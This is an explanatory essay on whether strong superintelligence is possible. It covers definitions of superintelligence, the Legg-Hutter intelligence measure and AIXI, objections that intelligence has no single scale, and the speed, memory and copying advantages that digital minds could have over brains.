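# Is strong superintelligence possible, and what does a symbolic cognitive architecture imply about it?

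## What the question asks

Superintelligence is hypothetical intelligence far above that of any human being. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) built on Good's idea in *Technological Singularity*, and wrote that he would be surprised if superintelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Many of the largest AI companies now aim to build human-level AI in the coming decade, so what lies above that level is now a practical question.

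Arguments about whether strong superintelligence is possible often go wrong because writers mean different things by "superintelligence" and "possible". "Superintelligence" can mean a machine that does everything people do, only a thousand times faster, or a machine with thoughts that no person could ever follow. "Possible" can mean that the laws of physics permit such a machine, or that a company could build it with the money and knowledge it has.

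### What counts as superintelligence

Most writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligent mind as one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). The most important words are "virtually all", because they exclude machines that excel at only one task. A pocket calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic, and the program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person, but neither can do anything else.

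Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform "any current cognitive system" across many general domains, according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. It does best on work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and also "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. It could do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people do tasks that other animals cannot.

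The forms of superintelligence perform differently even on a task as small as finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom nevertheless thinks that each form could eventually produce the others, so they could all indirectly achieve the same things. This depends on the large assumption that a qualitatively better mind can exist for a fast mind to build.

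Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the level usually placed below superintelligence, is a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues use the median human as their reference point in *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report from Google DeepMind. They think the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already outperform people in many respects but aren't yet general enough to be AGI.

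The same report sets an unusually concrete bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and learning available in 2010. It should also finish at least ten times faster. The experts' work would total more than 100,000 years of labour, about the effort of an entire specialised research field. The system must meet this bar on virtually all tasks, and it may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

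The definition fixes human tools at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a comparison with "humans" alone would have no fixed level. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match any superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent once a large group of people working alongside it adds virtually nothing to its performance. They set this aside, partly because it could put the bar much higher and partly because it suggests that people would have become superfluous, although people would still be needed to get the results they value from the system. The 2010 bar is a thought experiment that gives "far exceeds" a rough size. Nobody could assemble the expert groups needed to test a machine against it on every task.

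The word "strong" has no settled meaning. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that merely thinks fast and "strong superhumanity" for something more than greater speed, asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. A transhumanist *FAQ* applies the same contrast to "strong superintelligence", but adds that the line between weak and strong may not be clear-cut. Bostrom's 2014 book uses the phrase for a level of intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. The reference entry on superintelligence at LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, reserves it for a system whose design differs from that of the human brain. These usages conflict, since a billion copies of one simulated human brain, each running a thousand times faster than the original, might count as strong by Bostrom's usage and as weak by the others.

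From here on, strong superintelligence means a system that far exceeds human ability across virtually all domains of human interest, where "far" means meeting the DeepMind bar. This definition does not specify how the system works or whether any of its thoughts would be beyond human understanding.

### Degree and kind

A machine is superior in degree if it does what people can do in principle, but much faster, more widely or more accurately. Genewein and colleagues cite a recent example in which AI translated a program of some 500,000 lines from one programming language into another in under two weeks. Human programmers could do the same job and understand every line of the result, but it would take them far longer. A machine that took an afternoon to solve a research problem that would occupy mathematicians for three centuries would be vastly superior to them, but still only in degree.

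Superiority in kind means being able to think thoughts or solve problems that no human could understand or solve, even with unlimited time and tools. An example would be a correct proof that depends on an idea no mathematician could ever grasp, even with a machine to explain it. A very long proof made of easy steps would not qualify. Nobody could read a billion pages in a lifetime, but a person with unlimited time and notes could work through them.

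The pseudonymous writer DragonGod pressed this distinction in the LessWrong discussion *why do people think humans are stupid*. One participant restated the question as whether an AGI "can think a thought that no human could ever understand". The usual illustration is that chimpanzees do not grasp what a Turing machine is (an abstract mathematical model of a computer), and more years of lessons seem unlikely to help. But another participant attributed the chimpanzee's failure to a short life, a small working memory and the limited money anyone would spend on teaching it, all of which are differences of degree.

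Failing to understand an intelligence now is poor evidence that it differs from ours in kind. In another example from the discussion, a medieval lord watching someone make gunpowder would have no idea what was going on, but he could have learned the chemistry. Several participants replied to DragonGod that the distinction hardly matters in practice, because an opponent with a large enough advantage in degree wins anyway. That is a fair point about power and danger, but it doesn't settle the question about understanding.

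A system could meet Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence or the DeepMind bar without doing anything that people could not do with unlimited time and tools. Bostrom's definition only requires a system to do what people cannot do in practice. A system could meet the DeepMind bar by solving in one year what would have taken the experts fifty years.

### Three senses of "possible"

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is buildable in practice if someone could make it with knowledge, materials, energy and money that they could obtain. Anything buildable is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible, but the reverse is not true in either case.

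AIXI is the clearest case of a gap between the first two. It is a mathematically defined ideal agent that gets the highest possible score on one formal measure of intelligence. Its definition is consistent, so a most intelligent agent, by that measure, is logically possible. But no computer of any size can run AIXI, because no procedure can calculate its choices, so the argument fails for physical machines. This doesn't rule out strong superintelligence, which has to surpass large groups of experts but can fall well short of the ideal.

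Arguments from physics can also show that something is possible without showing how to build it. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, need no sleep and can copy themselves. If that is right, one sort of superiority in degree is physically possible, though faster thinking alone does not establish superiority in kind. The university lecture *Will computers ever become more* makes a similar distinction between possibility and practice. It says it is hard to see what could make it impossible in principle to duplicate a person's physical abilities in a machine, but grants that present-day robotics is nowhere near doing so.

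Doubts about whether superintelligence is possible in practice don't show that it is logically or physically impossible. The philosophy paper *what good superintelligent ai* (2025) concludes that there is too little reason to think superintelligence capable of solving major human problems is close enough to justify taking substantial risks to develop it. That conclusion could be correct even if someone builds such a system a century from now. Forecasts from trends also concern practical possibility. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, greater spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. That rate helps predict when a given machine might become affordable, but it cannot show that the required kind of mind is possible.

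### Symbols, networks and architectures

Definitions of superintelligence describe what a system can do and mostly leave out how it does it. A system's design matters if some designs can reach greater capability than others.

A symbolic system represents knowledge as explicit symbols and reasons by applying rules to them. Suppose a program stores two statements, that Anna is Ben's mother and that Ben is Carla's father, along with a rule that the mother of a parent is a grandmother. The program matches the statements to the rule and derives that Anna is Carla's grandmother. A person can read every step and correct a wrong conclusion by finding the faulty statement or rule. Some symbolic systems get their basic units from their own experience instead of a programmer's list. A concept-based architecture is one such design, and its units of memory and reasoning are concepts. One example is NARS,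 the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System of the computer scientist Pei Wang.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights on the connections between many simple units. Training adjusts these weights little by little until the network's outputs fit the examples in its training data. After training on enough text about families, a network will correctly output how Anna and Carla are related, though nobody wrote it a rule about grandmothers. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss a simpler kind, the image classifier, which calculates the probability that a given label fits a given picture. Changes too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier badly mislabel a picture. They take these errors as a sign that the network works by a method unlike ours, but deny that the errors alone prove it unintelligent.

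A cognitive architecture is the set of fixed structures and processes meant to produce a mind. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Thoughts on Architecture*, compares basic mechanisms such as memory and learning to the fixed walls of a building, and the knowledge and skills they acquire to furniture that can change. Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer scientist who helped found the field, identified an architecture with a symbol system capable of universal computation, meaning that with enough time and memory it could carry out any calculation that any computer can. Rosenbloom notes that identifying minds with symbol systems remains controversial. An architecture need not be purely symbolic, and Rosenbloom's own, Sigma, can incorporate neural networks.

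The choice of architecture might affect whether intelligence has a ceiling because, in Rosenbloom's account, the fixed part of an architecture both makes a range of variations possible and limits that range. If a dog's architecture cannot support algebra, a faster dog with a longer life will not learn any. The same could be true of people, in which case a machine with different fixed mechanisms might be superior to them in kind. Alternatively, the human architecture may already be capable of understanding everything that can be understood, and then a better design could add only speed, memory and accuracy. Newell's universal computation does not settle which is true, because being able to carry out a calculation step by step is different from understanding what it is about.

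### The main camps

Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many systems work together. Vinge expected a strongly superhuman mind to differ from ours profoundly, roughly as ours differs from an animal's. According to the post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, the physicist David Deutsch holds that people can explain anything that can be explained, so there is no qualitative gap between them and an AI. DragonGod similarly argues that humans are already universal learners who could come to understand anything understandable, but allows that a machine's advantage in degree might be huge. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence forms a single scale, and expect machines to combine superhuman strengths with weaknesses that people do not share. Vinge cites the mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher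 John Searle, who have argued against the prospect of thinking machines at any level of intelligence. Some designers of concept-based systems reason from the systems' architecture to a view of how capable any intelligence could become.

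## Whether intelligence has a scale and a maximum

Saying that a machine far exceeds people seems to require a scale for comparing them. The best-known mathematical scale comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, and AIXI gets the highest possible score on it.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the common core of psychologists' definitions of intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and defined each part of that phrase mathematically. An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins are tossed, and receives a reward for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy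 is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. With biased coins, a good agent notices the bias after enough rounds and changes its guess.

The whole measure fits on one line:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. This includes environments with an element of chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, where the total reward in any environment is at most 1. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. For example, a string of a trillion zeros is far less complex than a string of a trillion random digits, because a short program can print the zeros in a loop, but no program much shorter than the random digits will print them.

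The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight in an average, so some have to count for more. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected answer to "2, 4, 6, 8, ..." is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the mathematical definition.

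The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue. It is unclear where people would rank. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and wonder whether people would score very highly compared with some learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so it isn't straightforward to build a practical test from the formula, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

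A toy case with only three environments shows how the sum works. (Real environments would have far higher complexities.)

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Card game | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A's score is 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.256. B's is 0.4/4 + 0.9/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.241. A ranks as more intelligent even though B does much better in two of the three environments, because the coin game has more weight than the other two together.

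### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. Its task is to earn as much reward as possible in an unknown environment, assuming only that some program could simulate that environment. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) divides AIXI's calculation into learning and planning.

AIXI starts with a list of every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. Each program has a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. These weights form the prior, the probabilities AIXI assigns before it observes anything. After each action, AIXI removes every program that would have produced a different result and rescales the weights of the rest. Suppose two programs remain in a game with two levers. In the 3-bit program only the left lever gives a reward, and in the 5-bit program only the right one does. Their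 weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. If AIXI pulls the left lever and gets no reward, it removes the 3-bit program and pulls the right lever from then on.

AIXI plans by looking ahead a fixed number of steps. For each available action, it considers every possible response, every action it could take next, and so on to the last step. It averages the total reward over the remaining programs, assuming it will make the best choice at every later step, and takes the action with the highest average. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because pulling an unfamiliar lever has a high value whenever the information is likely to bring enough reward later.

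*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI as the Bayes-optimal agent for its prior, which means that no other agent gets more reward on average when environments are weighted by that prior. The Legg-Hutter measure uses the same weights, so AIXI gets the top score almost by definition. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is not necessarily the best agent in each environment. In Legg and Hutter's example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, yes is plainly the intelligent answer, but the man will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern and answers no will survive. A specialised program can likewise beat AIXI on a narrow set of tests, though Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI must eventually win as the set broadens, if it has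 seen the same training data.

No computer can run AIXI because some of the programs it must weigh run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them all, so the weighing would never end. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a computer cannot even produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the choice AIXI would make in its standard form. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, which is hard to establish. A computer can produce such a series for a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best and defines long-run value slightly differently. Its user could stop it at any moment and read off an answer, but would never know whether it had run long enough for the answer to settle.

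Veness and colleagues built a practical substitute. They replaced the list of all programs with a much smaller family of models, which predict the next bit of experience from the most recent ones, and replaced exhaustive planning with a random sample of possible futures. With 4 actions and 16 possible responses at each step, exhaustive planning ten steps ahead would cover about a billion billion futures. The agent had to learn each of several small games without knowing the rules. In one, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and gains 10 for opening the other. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. The agent came close to the best possible play in this game after 25,000 actions, with about ten seconds of computing for each move. It needed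 500,000 actions to master tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, and 5 million for a three-card poker game.

So a single general method can learn unrelated games from scratch, but only tiny ones and only slowly. Genewein and colleagues say that no one has yet found practical algorithms that scale up, and that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in score. They also say that training a large network to predict internet text can count as a rough approximation of AIXI's learning half, and that developers could then add planning. They see this as a reason to think the current approach to AI might go a long way, but call the argument neither complete nor conclusive.

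Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that agents a computer can run can score arbitrarily close to the mathematical maximum. Their proof uses an agent that looks up AIXI's early moves in a stored table and then makes any moves at all, because by then the remaining rewards hardly count. But nobody has a way to fill in such a table, which would need an entry for every possible history up to that point. The proof therefore shows that very high scores are possible in principle, but not how to build a machine that achieves them. The maximum also doesn't show how far above people a machine could score, since nobody knows the human score.

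The score also doesn't distinguish superiority in degree from superiority in kind, because it counts only reward. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of stored answers would deserve a high score if it performed well. Their score also ignores computing time, and they reject definitions, such as Pei Wang's, that make coping with limited resources part of intelligence. A real machine has to act before it has considered every possibility, so the best design we could build may look nothing like a simplified AIXI.

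### The choice of weights

An environment's complexity depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine, the general-purpose computer that runs the programs. A language with a built-in command for drawing mazes makes mazes simpler to describe. Suppose a new language swaps the complexities of the coin game and the maze in the toy case, giving the maze a complexity of 2 and the coin game 3. A's score falls to about 0.169 and B's rises to about 0.303. B now counts as more intelligent, although both agents act and earn as they did before.

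The usual defence is that changing the language changes any complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This hardly matters for a very complex object. But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of 10 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a thousand. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine can reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

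In *Bad Universal Priors*, Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be. They took an arbitrary rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing", and designed a reference machine that gives almost all the weight to one environment. In that environment, everything is normal while the agent follows the rule, but once it breaks the rule, its reward is zero forever. If AIXI uses this machine, it follows the rule whenever it expects even a small reward from doing so. Because it never breaks the rule, it never gets evidence that the punishment isn't real. They call this a dogmatic prior. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for every correctly predicted binary digit, a dogmatic AIXI can stick to a rule that earns only a third of the possible reward, while random guessing earns half.

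A dogmatic AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when a different machine sets the weights. Any rule that a computer can follow, including "do nothing", can also score close to the maximum under some machine's weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective and that AIXI is a "relative theory". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited time and program length, from taking any action.

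One proposal for excluding these contrived reference machines is to allow only machines that need short translators to and from some ordinary machine. But someone would still have to choose the ordinary machine, and Leike and Hutter's figures imply that a dogmatic machine can run its programs with only 7 extra bits, if AIXI is to obey the rule whenever it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward. Making the agent explore more is a better remedy for bad behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. However, exploration can be risky. Leike and Hutter describe one agent that eventually does well on average whatever its reference machine, but only by trying things that it has good reason to expect will be extremely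 harmful or dangerous. The intelligence measure would also still depend on the reference machine, even if the agent explored better.

The no-free-lunch theorems show that intelligence gives no advantage on average if we avoid choosing between problems by weighting them all equally. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997, proving that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A similar result holds for prediction. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three binary digits, and any rule that predicts the third digit from the first two, however clever, will be right for exactly four of them.

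Some critics have inferred from these theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems give all environments equal weight, while their measure does not. The reply succeeds, since the critics' argument would also prove that people cannot predict the weather better than chance. The theorems show that an agent can only be intelligent relative to some assumption about the environments it will meet. They do not limit how intelligent a machine can be in a world as regular as ours. Legg and Hutter allowed that a more general theorem might one day limit the agents that computers can run, but they knew of none.

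### Intelligence with many dimensions

The writer Kevin Kelly sees a more basic problem than the weights. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), published on his website The Technium, he argues that intelligence has no single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". If there were one dimension, he says, zoologists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, but they have no measurement for doing so. A squirrel can remember for years where several thousand acorns are, which no person could do, but its mind is dim in other respects. Kelly compares a mind to a symphony whose instruments differ in pitch and tempo as well as loudness.

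Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop the objection more carefully. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they deny that anyone can combine all the goals and environments into one number without arbitrary choices. Someone might list every type of task, weight each one and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56 according to Model X, but an equally plausible Model Y would give a very different result. Leike and Hutter proved an extreme version of this problem, in which the right choice of weights can put almost any agent near the top.

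The best evidence that intelligence has a single dimension is that people who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists explain this by a general factor called g. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that a correlation within one species is weak evidence about machines. Language models can already beat the average person on IQ tests, but that alone doesn't show they have human-level general intelligence. They call AI "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of minds that work like ours. On their nonlinear model, machines keep their uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses as they improve, and need not pass through a humanlike stage.

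### Being better in every domain

A comparison doesn't always need a single scale. Add to the toy case an agent C that earns 0.95 in the coin game, the maze and the card game. It scores about 0.386 in both languages, ahead of A and B. C would lead under any other positive weights too, because it earns more than A and B in every environment. We can therefore rank C first without deciding whether A or B is more intelligent. Strong superintelligence requires this kind of lead, across virtually all domains, rather than a high total. Kelly is right that many pairs of minds have no definite order, but "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning for a machine that leads in every domain.

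This reply fails if "everywhere" includes every environment that a program could simulate. Leike and Hutter proved that, across that class, no agent can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, because a program can wait for the first point at which two agents would act differently, then reward one choice forever and punish the other. However capable a machine is, some environment would reward only agents that make a particular mistake in arithmetic. Nobody cares about doing well there, so it is reasonable to count only domains of human interest, as the definition of strong superintelligence does. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the Legg-Hutter measure in a similar way, but warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. AIXI is therefore the proven maximum for a slightly different comparison from the one that makes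 sense of strong superintelligence.

The word "virtually" also allows for exceptions, and a machine that trails people in a few domains will rank below them if those domains are weighted heavily enough. If it leads by 0.3 in most domains and trails by 0.5 in the exceptions, it still comes out ahead overall unless the exceptions carry more than 37.5% of the weight. Someone who cared mostly about the exceptions could fairly rank people higher, but few other weightings would have that result. How people divide up domains also matters. A lead in "mathematics" could hide many individual problems on which the machine does worse than people, so the reply is strongest for a machine that leads on nearly every task and not just on the average for each subject.

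Kelly also doubts that such a machine will exist, as do Chilson and Schwitzgebel. This objection is separate from the claim that the idea is meaningless. Kelly predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He observes that machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut people, but that no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He attributes this to trade-offs, since a general-purpose tool does each job less well than a specialised one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as human and AI architectures differ, and the uneven abilities of current models fit that forecast.

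The trade-off argument implies that a general machine will lose to a specialised machine with the same resources, but not that it will lose to a person with far fewer. A collection of specialised programs could also count as a single superintelligent system if something reliably passed each task to the right program. In that case, Kelly's remark that machines as a class outperform people would count against him. New tasks would be the hard part, because no specialised program exists for them yet. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's forecast is harder to dismiss because it rests on how differently brains and machines work, though that difference need not leave people ahead at anything.

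Kelly also asks why people could not already be at the maximum, given that every other physical quantity seems to be finite. Computation does have physical limits, but that is no reason to expect them to be at the human level. His own examples suggest otherwise, since calculators surpass people at arithmetic and search engines at memory. People could still be at or near the limit in other dimensions, such as reasoning or invention. Whether they are depends on what constrains a brain and whether the same constraints would apply to a machine.

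## How a machine could think better than a brain

Computers work under very different constraints from brains, and Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems: faster input and output, faster processing, larger working memory, exact copying, shared learning and freedom to change hardware. All six grow with computing power. People also benefit from better computers, but machines benefit far more. A computer could have all six advantages and still be stupid, so each one needs an explanation of how it would improve thinking.

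### Input and speed

A person reading 250 words a minute needs more than six hours to read a 100,000-word book. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds. This speed helps when an answer depends on evidence scattered across more documents than anyone could read. For example, a doctor might remember a few hundred cases of a disease, while a machine could compare a new patient with every published case.

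The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep models of the world because their brains process far more information than they can take in or express. A machine without this limit might not need such abstract models, and so might never learn to form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that networks trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, but the researchers are unsure whether that is enough.

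Faster processing lets a machine do more steps in sequence, as in a long proof, or follow many lines of thought at once, as in a search through thousands of possible drugs. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the usual comparison with the brain, based partly on Bostrom's book.

| | Brain | Computer | Computer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second | About 2 billion clock cycles a second | About 10 million times |
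| Signal speed | At most some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second, using light | About a million times |
| Size | Has to fit inside a skull | Can fill a warehouse | |

The brain does better on power. It runs on about 20 watts, while a single large AI chip draws several hundred.

The first row of the table does not mean that computers think 10 million times faster than people. A clock cycle is one small step in a calculation, and the brain takes many steps at once, using at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse passed on just one signal a second, the brain would handle 50,000 signals for every operation of a 2-gigahertz processor that performs one operation per cycle. AI chips perform many operations per cycle, but nobody knows how many of them equal the work of one synapse. In a paper on digital minds, Kaj Sotala cites an estimate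 that simulating a whole brain in real time would take between 10^18 and 10^25 operations a second. The top of that range is 10 million times the bottom, so the uncertainty is as large as the speed advantage in the table. A machine that did not imitate a brain might need far fewer operations.

Signal speed is easier to interpret, because it limits how large a thinking system can be before communication between its parts becomes too slow. A nerve signal travelling at 300 metres a second takes about half a millisecond to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light crosses a 300-metre building in a five-hundredth of that time. Signals could therefore cross a computer the size of a warehouse faster than they cross a brain.

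### What a thousandfold speed-up is worth

A machine that thought 1,000 times faster than a person would do almost six weeks of a person's thinking in an hour, and about two years and nine months of it in a day.

Now suppose that a biologist's project takes 30 days, of which 20 go on thinking and 10 on waiting for cells to grow. The machine does the thinking in 29 minutes, but the cells still need ten days. It finishes in just over ten days, only three times faster than the biologist. In general, if waiting takes up a share w of the person's time and the machine thinks s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

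1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

| Share of the person's time spent waiting | Overall speed-up when s = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 500 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 10% | 9.9 |
| One third | 3.0 |

Even if waiting takes up only 1% of the time on a task, it removes more than nine-tenths of the gain from faster thinking. On any task where experts spend a tenth of their time waiting, faster thinking alone could not deliver the tenfold speed-up that the DeepMind bar requires.

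While the cells grew, however, the machine would have the equivalent of 27 years to study earlier results and design a next experiment that answered several questions at once. Fewer rounds of experiments would mean less waiting. It could also run experiments side by side, unless each one depended on the result of the last. Mathematics involves hardly any waiting, so a fast thinker would keep most of its advantage there.

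### Memory, copying and sharing

Working memory is what a mind can hold and use at one moment. A larger one could improve thinking because people often miss a connection between two ideas when they cannot keep both in mind. For example, no single engineer can hold the whole design of a modern airliner in mind, so engineers may not notice that a change to one part will cause a fault in another.

Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) that a simulated brain would not gain working memory just because its computer had more memory. People's working memories may differ mainly in how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information, which is more a matter of software than hardware. A machine with a huge working memory would also need good judgement about which ideas to connect, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster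 than the number of ideas. Four ideas form 6 pairs, but 1,000 ideas form 499,500.

Each new surgeon has to train for more than a decade, but a developer can make a thousand copies of a capable program, each with everything the original has learned. The developer can also save a copy, let the program try a risky approach and restore the saved version if the approach fails. But copying doesn't make any one copy smarter, and identical copies probably have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them could all make a mistake that someone in a varied group of people would have caught.

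Shared learning could make each copy better. People pass on what they know through speech and writing, and much of it gets lost, but copies of the same network can share the changes to their weights directly. If 1,000 copies practise on different problems, a training program can average the changes so that every copy benefits from all the practice. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could spend the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics that people discovered only five years ago. One machine thinking 1,000 times faster than a person would need 1,000 years for that. A thousand such machines could do it in a year, but only if they pooled what they learned without loss or duplication.

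Learning from others' experience can also mislead a system. Genewein and colleagues note that watching others act may not be enough to learn what one's own actions would cause. Suppose hospital records show that patients who took a certain drug died more often. A program might conclude that the drug kills people, when doctors had given it to the sickest patients.

Freedom to change hardware matters mainly because it lets the other advantages grow. An operator can move a program to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps even while it is running, or divide it among several machines, whereas a person cannot move to a better brain.

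### The argument from evolution

These advantages would make little difference if human thinking were already close to the best possible. Carlsmith argues that it is nowhere near any hard limit, because the brain has to fit inside a skull, run on little energy and carry the instructions for its own repair. Sotala adds that the size of the birth canal may limit the size of the brain but is unrelated to the point at which extra intelligence stops being useful, so it would be an odd coincidence if the two limits matched. Sotala allows that the returns from intelligence may have been diminishing all along, while remaining large enough for evolution to keep increasing it.

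Brains also did not evolve to do science. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that people can do science only by repurposing a general reasoning ability that evolved to help them survive. If they are right, a machine designed for research might do it better.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggests that people may be about the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation. Biological evolution usually takes hundreds of thousands of years to change a species much, but people went from the first farms to computers in roughly 10,000 years. A species that became just clever enough to build a civilisation would therefore build one long before evolution made it much cleverer. This is a good reason to think that people are near the minimum intelligence for civilisation, but it doesn't show how much more intelligent than people something could be. The argument also depends on the assumption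 that earlier species lacked intelligence rather than something else. Carlsmith observes that a single person without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that accumulated culture explains much of people's success.

Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a rough idea of how much changing a brain can achieve. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's argument that minor differences in brain size and wiring separate people from other apes, while machines will allow far greater changes. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Sotala cites, concludes that steady gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more hardware. But he also thinks evolution had to find better ways of thinking, because selection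 can enlarge a brain quickly and would have produced people much sooner if size were enough. More computing power might likewise achieve little without better algorithms.

### Trade-offs in the brain

Biology also provides the main argument that increasing intelligence takes steadily more resources. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) describes several ways to improve a brain and the drawbacks of each. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest. Communication between cells accounts for 80% of the energy used in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A larger brain needs longer connections, and thicker fibres to keep signals moving quickly along them. Doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40% faster. As brains grow, wiring therefore takes up a larger share of the space and leaves less for the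 cell bodies.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, and primates have benefited from them. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, compared with 1.4 kilograms for ours. But neurons can't keep shrinking. They send signals by opening tiny channels in their membranes, and heat alone can open a channel. A large fibre has so many channels that these accidental openings have little effect. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin concludes that some fibres are close to the physical limit, though he expects the brain as a whole to face diminishing returns rather than a hard limit.

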